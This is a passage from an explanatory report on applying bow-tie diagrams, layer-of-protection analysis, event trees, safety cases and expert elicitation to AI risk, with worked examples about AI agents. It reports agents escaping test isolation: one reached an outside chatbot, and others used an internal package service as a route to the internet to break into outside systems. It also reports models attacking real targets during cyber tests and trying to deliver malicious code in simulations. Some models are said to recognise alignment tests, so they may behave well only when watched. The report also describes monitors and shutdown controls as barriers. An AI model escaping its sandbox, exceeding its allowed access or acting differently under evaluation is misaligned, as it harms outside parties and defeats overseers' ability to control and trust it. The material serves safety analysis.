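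Another mistake is to draw the parts of one barrier as several barriers. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in a paper on the pitfalls of the method, often found a fire pump or shut-off valve drawn as a barrier by itself, although neither can do anything until something detects the fire or the leak. The agent's monitor misses 10% of unauthorised actions, and staff respond too late to 5% of alarms. If the company draws the monitor and the staff as separate barriers and multiplies their failure rates, it gets a combined failure rate of 0.5%. But a failure of either one lets the action through, so the actual rate is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 14.5%, which is 29 times higher.

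Analysts may also be tempted to include everything. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a drilling contractor's bow-tie for keeping a well under control, with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating "barriers". A reader would struggle to find the few that could stop an accident, and a manager who sees 52 boxes may conclude that nothing can go wrong. Applying the three tests usually leaves between one and five barriers on each threat line. Adding a barrier is also not always the right response when the existing ones are in poor condition. Manton and colleagues warn that if poor maintenance has weakened the old barriers, it is likely to weaken the new one too.

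### Putting numbers on the lines

The simplest way to put numbers on a bow-tie is *layer-of-protection analysis*, or LOPA, which chemical engineers have used for about thirty years. It takes one cause and one consequence at a time and multiplies the frequency of the cause by the probability of failure on demand of each barrier between them, meaning the chance that the barrier does not work when it is needed:

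f(harm) = f(threat) × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

In LOPA, barriers are called independent protection layers. They have to pass the same three tests as barriers in a bow-tie, according to *LOPA*, an article in the chemical engineering magazine CEP. The agent example has two cause-consequence pairs.

| Threat | Times a year | Preventive barrier fails | Monitor and staff fail | Outside defences fail | Harms a year |
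|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 200 | 0.04 | 0.145 | 0.3 | 0.348 |
| Wrongly configured test | 20 | 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.3 | 0.087 |

The sum is 0.435 harms a year, the same as in the event tree. An analyst normally compares each pair with a limit on the risk the company will accept. This can mislead when several threats lead to the same harm. If the limit were 0.4 harms a year, each pair would pass even though the total exceeds the limit.

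*Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* describes the results as an order-of-magnitude approximation, valid only if the analyst follows the rules, and considers the judgement of an experienced team still the best method for most scenarios. People most often misapply the rule about which barriers to count. Primatech, a consultancy, notes that such mistakes are common and that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another, as the permission check does here.

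Independence matters most, because the formula cannot include a conditional probability. In the version of the example where the outside defences fail after 80% of missed alarms, the event tree gives 0.935 harms a year. A LOPA analyst can only count the outside defences as independent or leave them out. Counting them gives 0.435, less than half the true figure. Leaving them out, as the rules require, gives 10 × 0.145 = 1.45, which is too high but safer than an underestimate. The company also cannot audit those defences, so a strict analyst would report 1.45.

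### What the drawing drops

The bow-tie and the event tree give the same number of harms in the simple version of the example, but the event tree contains more information, because the order of its barriers affects both the probabilities and the branch points. Manton and colleagues ask for the barriers on a bow-tie to appear in the order in which they would operate, but this only affects the layout, and swapping two boxes does not change the calculation.

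The bow-tie also leaves out the sequences that a barrier stops. It shows only the line that continues to the consequence, as CCPS and the Energy Institute acknowledge. The agent's event tree had five paths, but the right side of the bow-tie shows only the one where everything fails. It omits the 8.55 times a year that staff halt the run, and it doesn't distinguish an alarm that never sounded from one that somebody answered too late.

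Unlike the end states of an event tree, the consequences on a bow-tie can overlap, so adding their frequencies can count the same action twice. Suppose the company divides the lasting damage into destroyed records and leaked data, and each occurs 0.3 times a year. The two frequencies add up to 0.6, but only 0.435 actions a year do any harm, because some do both.

An event tree can also include chance factors, such as the wind direction or the moment of ignition, as branch points, whereas a bow-tie normally includes only barriers. Nobody died at Buncefield, and Manton and colleagues attribute that to the timing, which is not a barrier. It was six o'clock on a Sunday morning, and nobody was working in the industrial estate next door.

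### What is it good for?

A bow-tie can be read by operators and managers who would struggle with the hundreds of pages of a full safety study, and it can also show who is responsible. Manton and colleagues want each barrier to have an owner, a single role on the site whose job is to make sure it works. In the agent example, the head of infrastructure might own the permission check, the test lead the review, and the operations manager the monitor and the staff rota. Nobody at the company can own the outside defences, so the last barrier before the damage has no owner, and that gap is worth a manager's attention.

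A company that keeps the diagram up to date can colour each barrier by its present condition. If the monitor is down for an upgrade, its box is red, and the manager can see that only somebody else's defences would limit an unauthorised action and has to decide whether testing should continue. Johnson and colleagues recommend simple colours over numerical scores, which they warn people can game. Some firms tried scores and moved away from them. Johnson and colleagues also caution against drawing too many diagrams. They think 20 to 30 would be enough for a large refinery, while Engineers Australia's *Bow Tie Diagrams* puts the number in the hundreds and says this makes the method less practical.

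Critics say that the bow-tie oversimplifies because it appears to show accidents running in a line from cause to effect. Safety researchers such as Nancy Leveson and Erik Hollnagel have long argued that accidents in complex systems do not happen this way. Cowley and colleagues call the criticism unfair. CCPS and the Energy Institute reply that the diagram requires no assumption about how a barrier fails, which may be a complex process. They say its purpose is to work out what has to go right and how to make sure that it does. Krishna, McGrath and colleagues, in *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, also deny that the method depends on linear causes. Several of them worked on the CCPS and Energy Institute guide, so this defence comes from the developers themselves.

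It is a good answer to part of the charge, because a team can use any theory of accidents to fill in the degradation factors. But each factor is attached to a single barrier, and some causes weaken many barriers at once. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* describes safety culture and management as influences that can link barriers people normally treat as independent. If an AI company rushes a release, the reviewer may skim the configuration, the staff rota may have gaps, and the list of permitted systems may be put together carelessly. A bow-tie would show these as three small problems under separate barriers, without showing their shared cause.

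The other criticism is that a bow-tie only records what people already know. CCPS and the Energy Institute agree that the method does not identify hazards and that a team should find them first by other means. On a chemical plant that usually means a hazard and operability study, in which specialists go through the process step by step and ask what would happen if, say, the flow were too high or reversed. For AI, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends bow-ties to developers because the method is simple and concentrates on controls, but lists it among the techniques for analysing risks already identified and advises against relying on any single technique. The agent's bow-tie, for example, has no line for a malicious web page that gives the agent new instructions, and if nobody in the workshop thinks of one, nothing in the finished diagram will show that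 it is missing.

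## How are they used to develop AI scenarios?

Every event tree or bow-tie starts with a worry, which at an AI company may be as vague as "one of our agents could get out". An analyst turns the worry into a tree by finding an observable event, working out what might respond to it, and deciding where the tree should stop. A real incident is good for practice because it supplies at least one complete path.

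### From a worry to a tree

OpenAI had such an incident on 20 September 2026. An agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. A faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, let the agent send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives this timeline in its report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's account of how it controls its most advanced models.

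"A training job sends data to an address outside the training environment" is a better initiating event than "an agent gets out," which is too vague. A network log would record it, and it happens before anyone is harmed. The faulty DNS setting is a condition that existed before the agent did anything. Touzet and colleagues want a scenario to include such conditions, along with the hazard that starts it, the later events in causal order, the points where a barrier may work or fail, and the final harm.

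At each later event, the analyst asks what could respond. In September, the monitor responded. If it had missed the question, the job might have run to its end, or somebody might have noticed a side effect. An earlier OpenAI incident suggests how a side effect could attract attention. In July, models in a cybersecurity test got past their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had used an internal service for software packages as a message board and a route to the internet. That service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security response the next day. An analyst who knew this might add a branch point for a breakdown that happens to attract attention, but should give it little credit because nobody can test it or rely on it.

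"Somebody stops the job" also needs a time limit, which depends on what the agent could do in the meantime. A limit of two and a half hours may be short enough for a question to a chatbot, but it could be far too long for a model that can break into another company.

OpenAI now has a central control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September more than two hours passed between the start of the human review and the stop, so a faster switch would have helped only if the delay came from carrying out the decision rather than making it. According to 日本時事新聞, the company also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so that path no longer depends on a human decision. If the control system fails, the most advanced research models stop producing output, so in the tree this failure leads to a lost experiment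 instead of harm. None of these measures shortens the time before the alarm.

The tree could be extended almost indefinitely, to cover what the chatbot's owner does with the question and whether a newspaper hears of it. It is sensible to stop when another branch would no longer change what the company does. Stopping at "data left the environment" would be too early, because the July and September incidents would then have the same end state.

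A tree is also valid only for the stage of development it describes. OpenAI distinguishes research, use by its own staff and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Sending data to an outside address is then routine, so the tree would need a different initiating event, such as "the model sends confidential data to an unapproved recipient".

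### Choosing a few scenarios from many

A dozen initiating events with five branch points each can produce hundreds of paths, too many for a team to study in detail. Touzet and colleagues recommend starting with the scenarios likely to contribute most to the total risk. They mention several ways to find these, such as looking for minimal cut sets that contain only one failure. Engineers also score each way a component can fail by its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. For cyber attacks, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks, the steps at which a defence would disrupt the attackers most.

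Analysts can't know each scenario's share of the risk before calculating it, so to choose scenarios by their share, they usually make a rough tree for every initiating event, with probabilities accurate only to a factor of ten, and then analyse a few in detail. If one tree represents a group of similar scenarios, it must start from the frequency of the whole group. For example, if five kinds of mistake each cause two unauthorised commands a year and meet the same barriers, a tree representing all five must start from 10 commands a year. Starting from 2 would leave out four-fifths of the group's risk.

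Rough rankings can also exclude the scenarios that matter most. A catastrophe given a guessed probability of one in a million will fall to the bottom of the list, even though the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Touzet and colleagues warn that teams short of time may underestimate catastrophic outcomes. It is prudent to keep at least one scenario for the worst credible outcome, whatever its rank, and to record why the others were dropped.

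### Two published sketches

Published examples for AI are still few and brief. In 2017, Barrett and Baum used fault trees to map how an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, might cause a catastrophe, but they did not quantify them. Koessler and Schuett made an early proposal in 2023 that AI companies use bow-ties. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues sketched an event tree and a bow-tie, each in a few lines of a table comparing techniques.

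The event tree starts when a developer releases a model "without sufficient safeguards". The model can write highly convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or access. Three yes-or-no questions follow.

| Does somebody adapt the model for attacks? | Do existing defences detect the new method? | Do attackers compromise critical infrastructure? | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
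| No | Not reached | Not reached | No attack |
| Yes | Yes | Not reached | Attack detected |
| Yes | No | No | Minor disruption |
| Yes | No | Yes | Widespread power failure |

Touzet and colleagues give the last two end states as examples, and the first two follow from the questions. The tree correctly leaves out branches that no longer matter, but its initiating event combines a release with insufficient safeguards. Anyone can observe a release, but whether the safeguards were sufficient becomes clear only afterwards. The wording also assumes that a barrier has already failed, so the tree cannot show how much a better safeguard would help. It would be more useful to start from the release alone and make the safeguard the first branch point.

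A bigger difficulty is that a model is released once but people may use it for thousands of attacks. The defences will detect some and miss others, so the second question has no single answer. The analyst could instead start from one phishing campaign against one electricity company. Suppose there are 5,000 such campaigns a year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a power failure. The expected number of failures is 0.5 a year, and if the campaigns are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. A reader who saw only the one-in-10,000 figure would probably think the risk was negligible.

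The tree also goes from an undetected attack to the power grid in one step. In between, the attackers would have to use a stolen password, move from the office network to the one that controls the equipment, and defeat the operators' efforts to restore power. A barrier could be placed at each of these steps, and an electricity company would need to see the steps before it could decide which barriers to strengthen.

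The bow-tie's top event is "human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". Several entries around it would fail the tests that chemical engineers apply.

| Entry | Place in the bow-tie | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI develops unexpected capabilities | Threat | Not enough by itself to cause a loss of control |
| Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave | Preventive barrier | Finds a problem but doesn't stop it |
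| Interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings | Preventive barrier | May detect a problem, but somebody still has to act |
| Limited computing power | Preventive barrier | Could qualify if something enforces the limit |
| Human oversight of the system's actions | Mitigating barrier | People have already lost control |
| The AI acquires new resources | Consequence | A step towards global catastrophe, which the bow-tie lists separately |

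The clearest mistake is listing human oversight as a mitigating barrier. If oversight still works, the top event has not happened, so it belongs on the left with the preventive barriers. An internationally coordinated shutdown is easier to defend as a mitigating barrier, because cutting the power to a data centre does not need the agent's cooperation. The top event is also too vague for anyone to count how often it happens. "The agent keeps running for a minute after an operator orders it to stop" is narrower, but a company could test for it.

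The few lines in the table show how much work remains to turn a named danger into a diagram that someone could calculate with or act on, though it would be unfair to judge them as a finished analysis.

### Working from both ends

Both sketches begin with a danger that people already discuss. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the search for hazards more systematic. The assessor starts with the "aspects" of an AI system, which are its capabilities, its knowledge, and its affordances (the tools and access it has), and asks what hazards are closely related to each one. A hazard may come from competence, as when an agent is good at finding weaknesses in software, or from incompetence, as when it misreads its instructions.

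The assessor then traces pathways in both directions. Working forward from the agent's skill with software, the assessor might get to a stolen password, then a hospital's network, then its patient records. Working backward from a hospital that cannot read its records, the assessor finds that somebody or something must have altered the records, and that the backups must have been missing or damaged too. The forward search could easily have missed the backups. The backward search may also lead to a capability that nobody has tested, such as finding and deleting backups, which the company can test next.

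Harm can also grow along a pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues' pathways include what they call propagation operators, such as the accumulation of many small harms or the correlation of failures across systems. An event tree that follows only one copy of an agent won't show the difference between that copy giving a hospital a wrong dose and ten thousand copies making the same error on the same day.

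For the results, the framework uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood has nine, each with a defined range of odds. A matrix turns the two into one of ten risk levels. For likelihood, the suggested formula is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

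This is an event tree with three branch points, reduced to its worst path. It suits scenarios of deliberate misuse but not ones in which an agent misreads its instructions, because those involve no misuse.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that reporting a band is more honest than reporting an exact figure when an event is new or rare and there is little or no past data. That is reasonable, but multiplying bands widens them. Suppose the capability exists with a probability between 0.1 and 1, somebody misuses it with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and harm follows with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01. Each band spans a factor of ten, but their product spans a factor of a thousand, from one in a million to one in a thousand. An assessor who reports the result as a band spanning only a factor of ten expresses more confidence than the inputs justify.

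The matrix sorts 54 combinations of likelihood and severity (nine bands by six) into ten risk levels, so a rare catastrophe may get the same level as a frequent, smaller harm. This is the loss of information that Kaplan and Garrick objected to. The assessor should therefore report the likelihood and severity bands alongside the level.

Wisakanto and colleagues compare analysing modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A new version of a model may find a route to an incident that was closed to the old one, so the diagrams need revising whenever the model, its tools or its access changes. At a leading developer, that could be every few weeks.

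### Scenarios and safety cases

Most structured safety work on advanced AI has used safety cases rather than event trees or bow-ties. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument begins with a claim, such as "this agent will not do lasting damage during testing", and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Feakins and colleagues also look for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail.

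An event tree starts from a failure, whereas a safety case starts from a conclusion and gathers the evidence needed to support it. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case therefore cannot replace scenarios. Its writers need only enough evidence to make their claim credible, so they have no reason to map every path to harm. They also often replace a claim they cannot test with a related one that they can. For example, they may replace "no criminal could use this model to attack a bank" with "the model failed these twelve hacking exercises", which leaves out the ways a criminal could still succeed.

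Touzet and colleagues also draw on Nancy Leveson, who criticised safety cases in 2011 for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, so she thought they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents the safety case as one way to do it. Supporters of safety cases can point out that an event tree does not provide this explanation. Even if the tree gives an estimate of 0.435 harms a year, somebody still has to argue that this rate is acceptable and that the numbers behind it are credible. A safety case can also use evidence that doesn't fit into a sequence of events, such as a mathematical proof about a piece of software.

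Unlike a list of scenarios, a safety case can cover scenarios that nobody has thought of. If a machine has no connection to the outside world, no attack over the internet can start from it, including attacks that no analyst has imagined. But the argument depends on its premise, which can be false. In OpenAI's September incident, a safety case that assumed the training environment had no internet access would have been wrong from the start, while an event tree that began with data leaving the environment would still have applied.

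The difficulty remains even when a safety case uses numbers. If an argument needs 20 separate claims to be true, and each is 99 per cent certain, the conclusion is only about 82 per cent certain, assuming the claims are independent. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that any risk model built from many parts has the same problem. They see the two methods as complementary, with scenarios and their estimated probabilities serving as evidence in the safety case. Developing the scenarios first seems right, because a company's claim to have found all the important hazards is hard to defend without a record of how it looked for them.

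### What rules require and companies publish

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring this kind of analysis. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Companies that sign the code must develop scenarios for each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most advanced models). Under Measure 3.3, they must then use at least state-of-the-art methods to model the risk, build on those scenarios, and take into account what they have learned from tests and other evidence. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

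The code does not specify a modelling method. It asks only for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, and a label such as "moderate" can count as an estimate. A company normally decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the AI model with tiers defined by capabilities, and may also use risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues object to this reliance on capabilities because a test score is an input to a risk model and does not by itself show how often harm will occur or how bad it will be. The code also requires a detailed justification for going ahead, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This resembles a safety case with its defeaters.

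The code is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a developer that does not follow it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 requires less analysis but more publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds and apply safeguards. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal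 use of their models. The section does not mention scenarios or risk modelling, and a developer could comply without estimating any probabilities.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules. The company writes that it develops risk scenarios, models systemic risks, and estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber attacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It publishes its capability tiers but not the scenarios or the estimates, and it calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory.

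In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) run on their most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

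OpenAI's framework doesn't use an event tree or a bow-tie to describe its risk assessment. In a late 2025 review of published work on AI scenarios, Touzet and colleagues mentioned none by any developer and found that the public examples usually cover only part of the path from hazard to harm. A developer may have published one since then, and companies may well draw them internally. But outsiders have no diagram to help them check how OpenAI gets from a dangerous capability to an estimate of harm.

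## Where do the probabilities for AI come from?

An event tree needs numbers for how often the initiating event happens, how likely each branch is, and how much harm each end state does. An AI agent lacks the service history that a reactor's pumps and valves have, and its developer will probably replace it before it builds one up. Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. Some researchers now also use AI models to simulate expert judgement. Each source is better for some numbers than for others.

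| Source | Frequency of the initiating event | Branch probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Rate per run only | Good, if the trials resemble real use | Very little |
| Incident records | Good, if somebody also counts the opportunities | Poor, because a barrier's successes often go unrecorded | Good for harms that have already happened |
| Human experts | Possible, with wide disagreement | Possible, with less disagreement | Possible, with wide disagreement |
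| AI models as experts | Often well below human estimates | Close to human estimates | Often well below human estimates |

### What 300 clean trials can prove

Tests are the natural source for a branch probability, because a company can run a barrier many times and count the failures. Suppose the company in the agent example buys a new monitor, tries it on 300 unauthorised actions, and it catches them all. The probability of a miss is still not zero. If it is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, that chance falls to 5 per cent when

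(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the new monitor catches all 300 actions in the test, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent, because a monitor that missed 1 per cent or more would produce this result less than one time in twenty. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. When there are no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that a barrier fails less than once in 1,000 times, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

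The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were really 20 scenarios repeated 15 times each, and the monitor either always catches a given scenario or always misses it, the company has only 20 independent results and the bound is 14 per cent.

The trials also have to resemble real use, which is much harder to achieve when a model may recognise a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, says that in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that nine of the 10 were among 43 runs of its model Mythos 5. AISI's *Investigating alignment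 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Nine in 43 runs is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 per cent. The figure comes from one challenge under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, so an analyst could not use it for an agent doing a company's accounts.

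In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up by testing eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and measuring how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside its task. Mythos 5 tried in 60 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did.

Neither zero can safely be used to bound real behaviour. GPT-5.5 usually held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might go further where there are fewer. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising the test.

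Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in nine out of ten trials. Of 300 clean trials, only about 30 then help to estimate how often it misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, and the upper bound on that rate is close to 10 per cent. If it suspects a test in every trial, the trials provide no upper bound on that rate.

A test can also overstate how often a model misbehaves, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra attempted the delivery in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its rate in real use could be higher or lower than 32 per cent, and more trials of the same kind would not show which.

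Analysts also cannot rely on asking a model what it would do. In a replay of the July incident, six of the seven models often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm real people.

Tests are less useful for estimating the other two numbers, frequency and severity. They can show that an agent oversteps in 1 per cent of runs, but the yearly frequency also depends on how many runs the company plans. They show even less about severity, because a well-designed test prevents the harm an overstep would cause.

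### Counting incidents

The most direct way to estimate the frequency of an initiating event is to divide the number of past events by the number of opportunities for one. Both can be hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from runs in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

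Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, almost entirely because of what was counted as an opportunity. The wider search included many logs unrelated to cybersecurity. The smaller total is much closer to the right one for an event tree about cybersecurity tests that might reach the internet, although the company now knows that total was incomplete.

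The four cases also shared a cause, a faulty configuration in one outside partner's tests that connected Claude to the internet after it had been told there was no connection. Correcting that fault should lower the rate, so the old figure would be a poor forecast for the following year. It would also be a poor forecast for a new partner with a different fault.

Public records have further gaps. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried that developers publicise good results and leave out failures, and that records often lack detail about what the AI system did. Databases of software weaknesses usually don't record whether AI helped someone exploit them. As attackers use AI more routinely, attacks made without it will become harder to find for comparison.

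Incident records are more useful than tests for estimating severity because they describe real losses, although sources can differ widely on the amount of damage. They can't show how severe an accident worse than any so far would be. They also seldom give a branch probability, because calculating how often a barrier fails requires counting the times it worked, and few people report those.

### Asking experts in six steps

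When tests and records don't provide enough data to estimate a probability, analysts ask experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, describe the most developed procedure for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It has six steps and estimates how much AI adds to an existing risk, such as cybercrime. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, published earlier that year, explored how experts could turn scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into risk estimates.

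Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, each defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cybercrime, this gives 560 combinations. They then remove the implausible ones and favour those that have been common in the past or in which AI should make a difference. This biases the selection towards familiar attacks, which they accept because they are looking only about 12 months ahead.

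Next the team divides each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers (N), the attempts each makes in a year (A), the probability of success at each step (s₁ to sₙ), and the damage from a successful attack (D). Roughly, the expected damage in a year is

N × A × P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) × D

In event-tree terms, N × A is the initiating frequency, the conditional probabilities are the branch probabilities, and D is the severity. The formula follows a single path because the method avoids steps where the attack could take different paths.

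In the third step, the team estimates a baseline value of every parameter for a world without AI, using past frequencies, case studies and a specialist's review.

To test whether such a review catches errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. For one step, the team had changed its best guess from 50 to 85 per cent, and the expert suggested 60. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was only one expert, who knew in advance that some values might be false. In a stronger test, the researchers would give no warning and would also count objections to the nine genuine values.

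The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements that could show how much AI changes each parameter. Most are currently benchmarks, because they cost little and apply to many models. The team ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five, from easy to hard. It wants benchmarks that the best models are still far from completing, so each one will need to be replaced as models improve.

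The fifth step connects the indicators to the parameters. Experts imagine a model that succeeds more than nine times in ten on a given task and usually fails on harder ones. They estimate how likely criminals with full access to this model would be to succeed at this step of the attack. Repeating the estimate for each of the five tasks gives a rough curve relating ability to risk. The team can then use a new model's benchmark score to place it on the curve without consulting the experts again.

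The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the material and makes estimates alone. The group then discusses its disagreements, with experienced forecasters questioning people's reasons. Afterwards each expert makes a second estimate in private, with no obligation to agree with the others or change their mind, and the team combines these estimates. For every value, an expert gives the lowest plausible figure, the highest plausible figure, a best guess, and their confidence, between 50 and 100 per cent, that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to curb overconfidence.

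Finally, the team turns each expert's answers into probability distributions. It then combines them by Monte Carlo simulation in a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, so it never combines a pessimist's estimate for one step with an optimist's estimate for the next.

Small changes in several parameters can multiply into a large change in expected damage. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8 per cent and $250,000, the expected damage is $72 million, which is 3.6 times as high although no parameter has doubled. Errors multiply in the same way, so if all four estimates are twice their true values, the result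 is 16 times the true value.

### What the experts estimated

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from security contests, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software weaknesses. Neither directly measures the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

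The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert had to give a best guess, with a range and reasons, for ten parameters at each of five levels of ability, and then revise these 50 guesses. One such model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

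In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could complete both benchmarks. No single parameter accounted for the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The team calls the figures illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

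The disagreements among the nine experts may be more informative than the totals. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 while a quantity has no upper limit. Frequency and severity depend on those quantities, and tests do little to help estimate either.

Some experts were also much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, and found correlations from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate only a third as high, while another gave the same answer for every level of ability. With nine experts, such slips can noticeably affect the result.

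### Can AI models stand in for the experts?

The nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, more than human experts could realistically supply, so the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison with people was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the human figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the people did, but this may only reflect that five experts simulated by one model vary less in their opinions than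 nine people. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI, so their risk totals may well be too low.

They may also be closer to the truth, since nobody knows the true values. The simulated experts gave less weight to success on Cybench because its tasks are contest puzzles, which is a good reason for caution.

Before using the simulated experts widely, the team tested an earlier version in four ways. It could roughly predict how long human teams took to solve Cybench tasks. Its risk estimates rose with task difficulty and changed sensibly when the attacker became more skilled or the defender better prepared. In the fourth test, the trends in its estimates and the reasons it gave agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts.

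That last result is weaker than it may sound because the two human groups differed. A simulated expert that matched one group could not match both, and the test does not show which group was right. Jackson and colleagues conclude more broadly that even the human estimates are an uncertain standard. The second test also gave some inconsistent results. In the cyber study, the simulated experts sometimes predicted less additional risk from a model that could do a harder task, although by definition it could also do all the easier ones.

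Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the systems supplying the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A model capable enough to recognise a safety assessment might give biased answers. They do not reject the method, since human experts are scarce, but they want people to supervise it and researchers to validate it. For now, simulated experts seem most useful for filling in branch probabilities and identifying which estimates human experts should review.

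### Do such numbers help or mislead?

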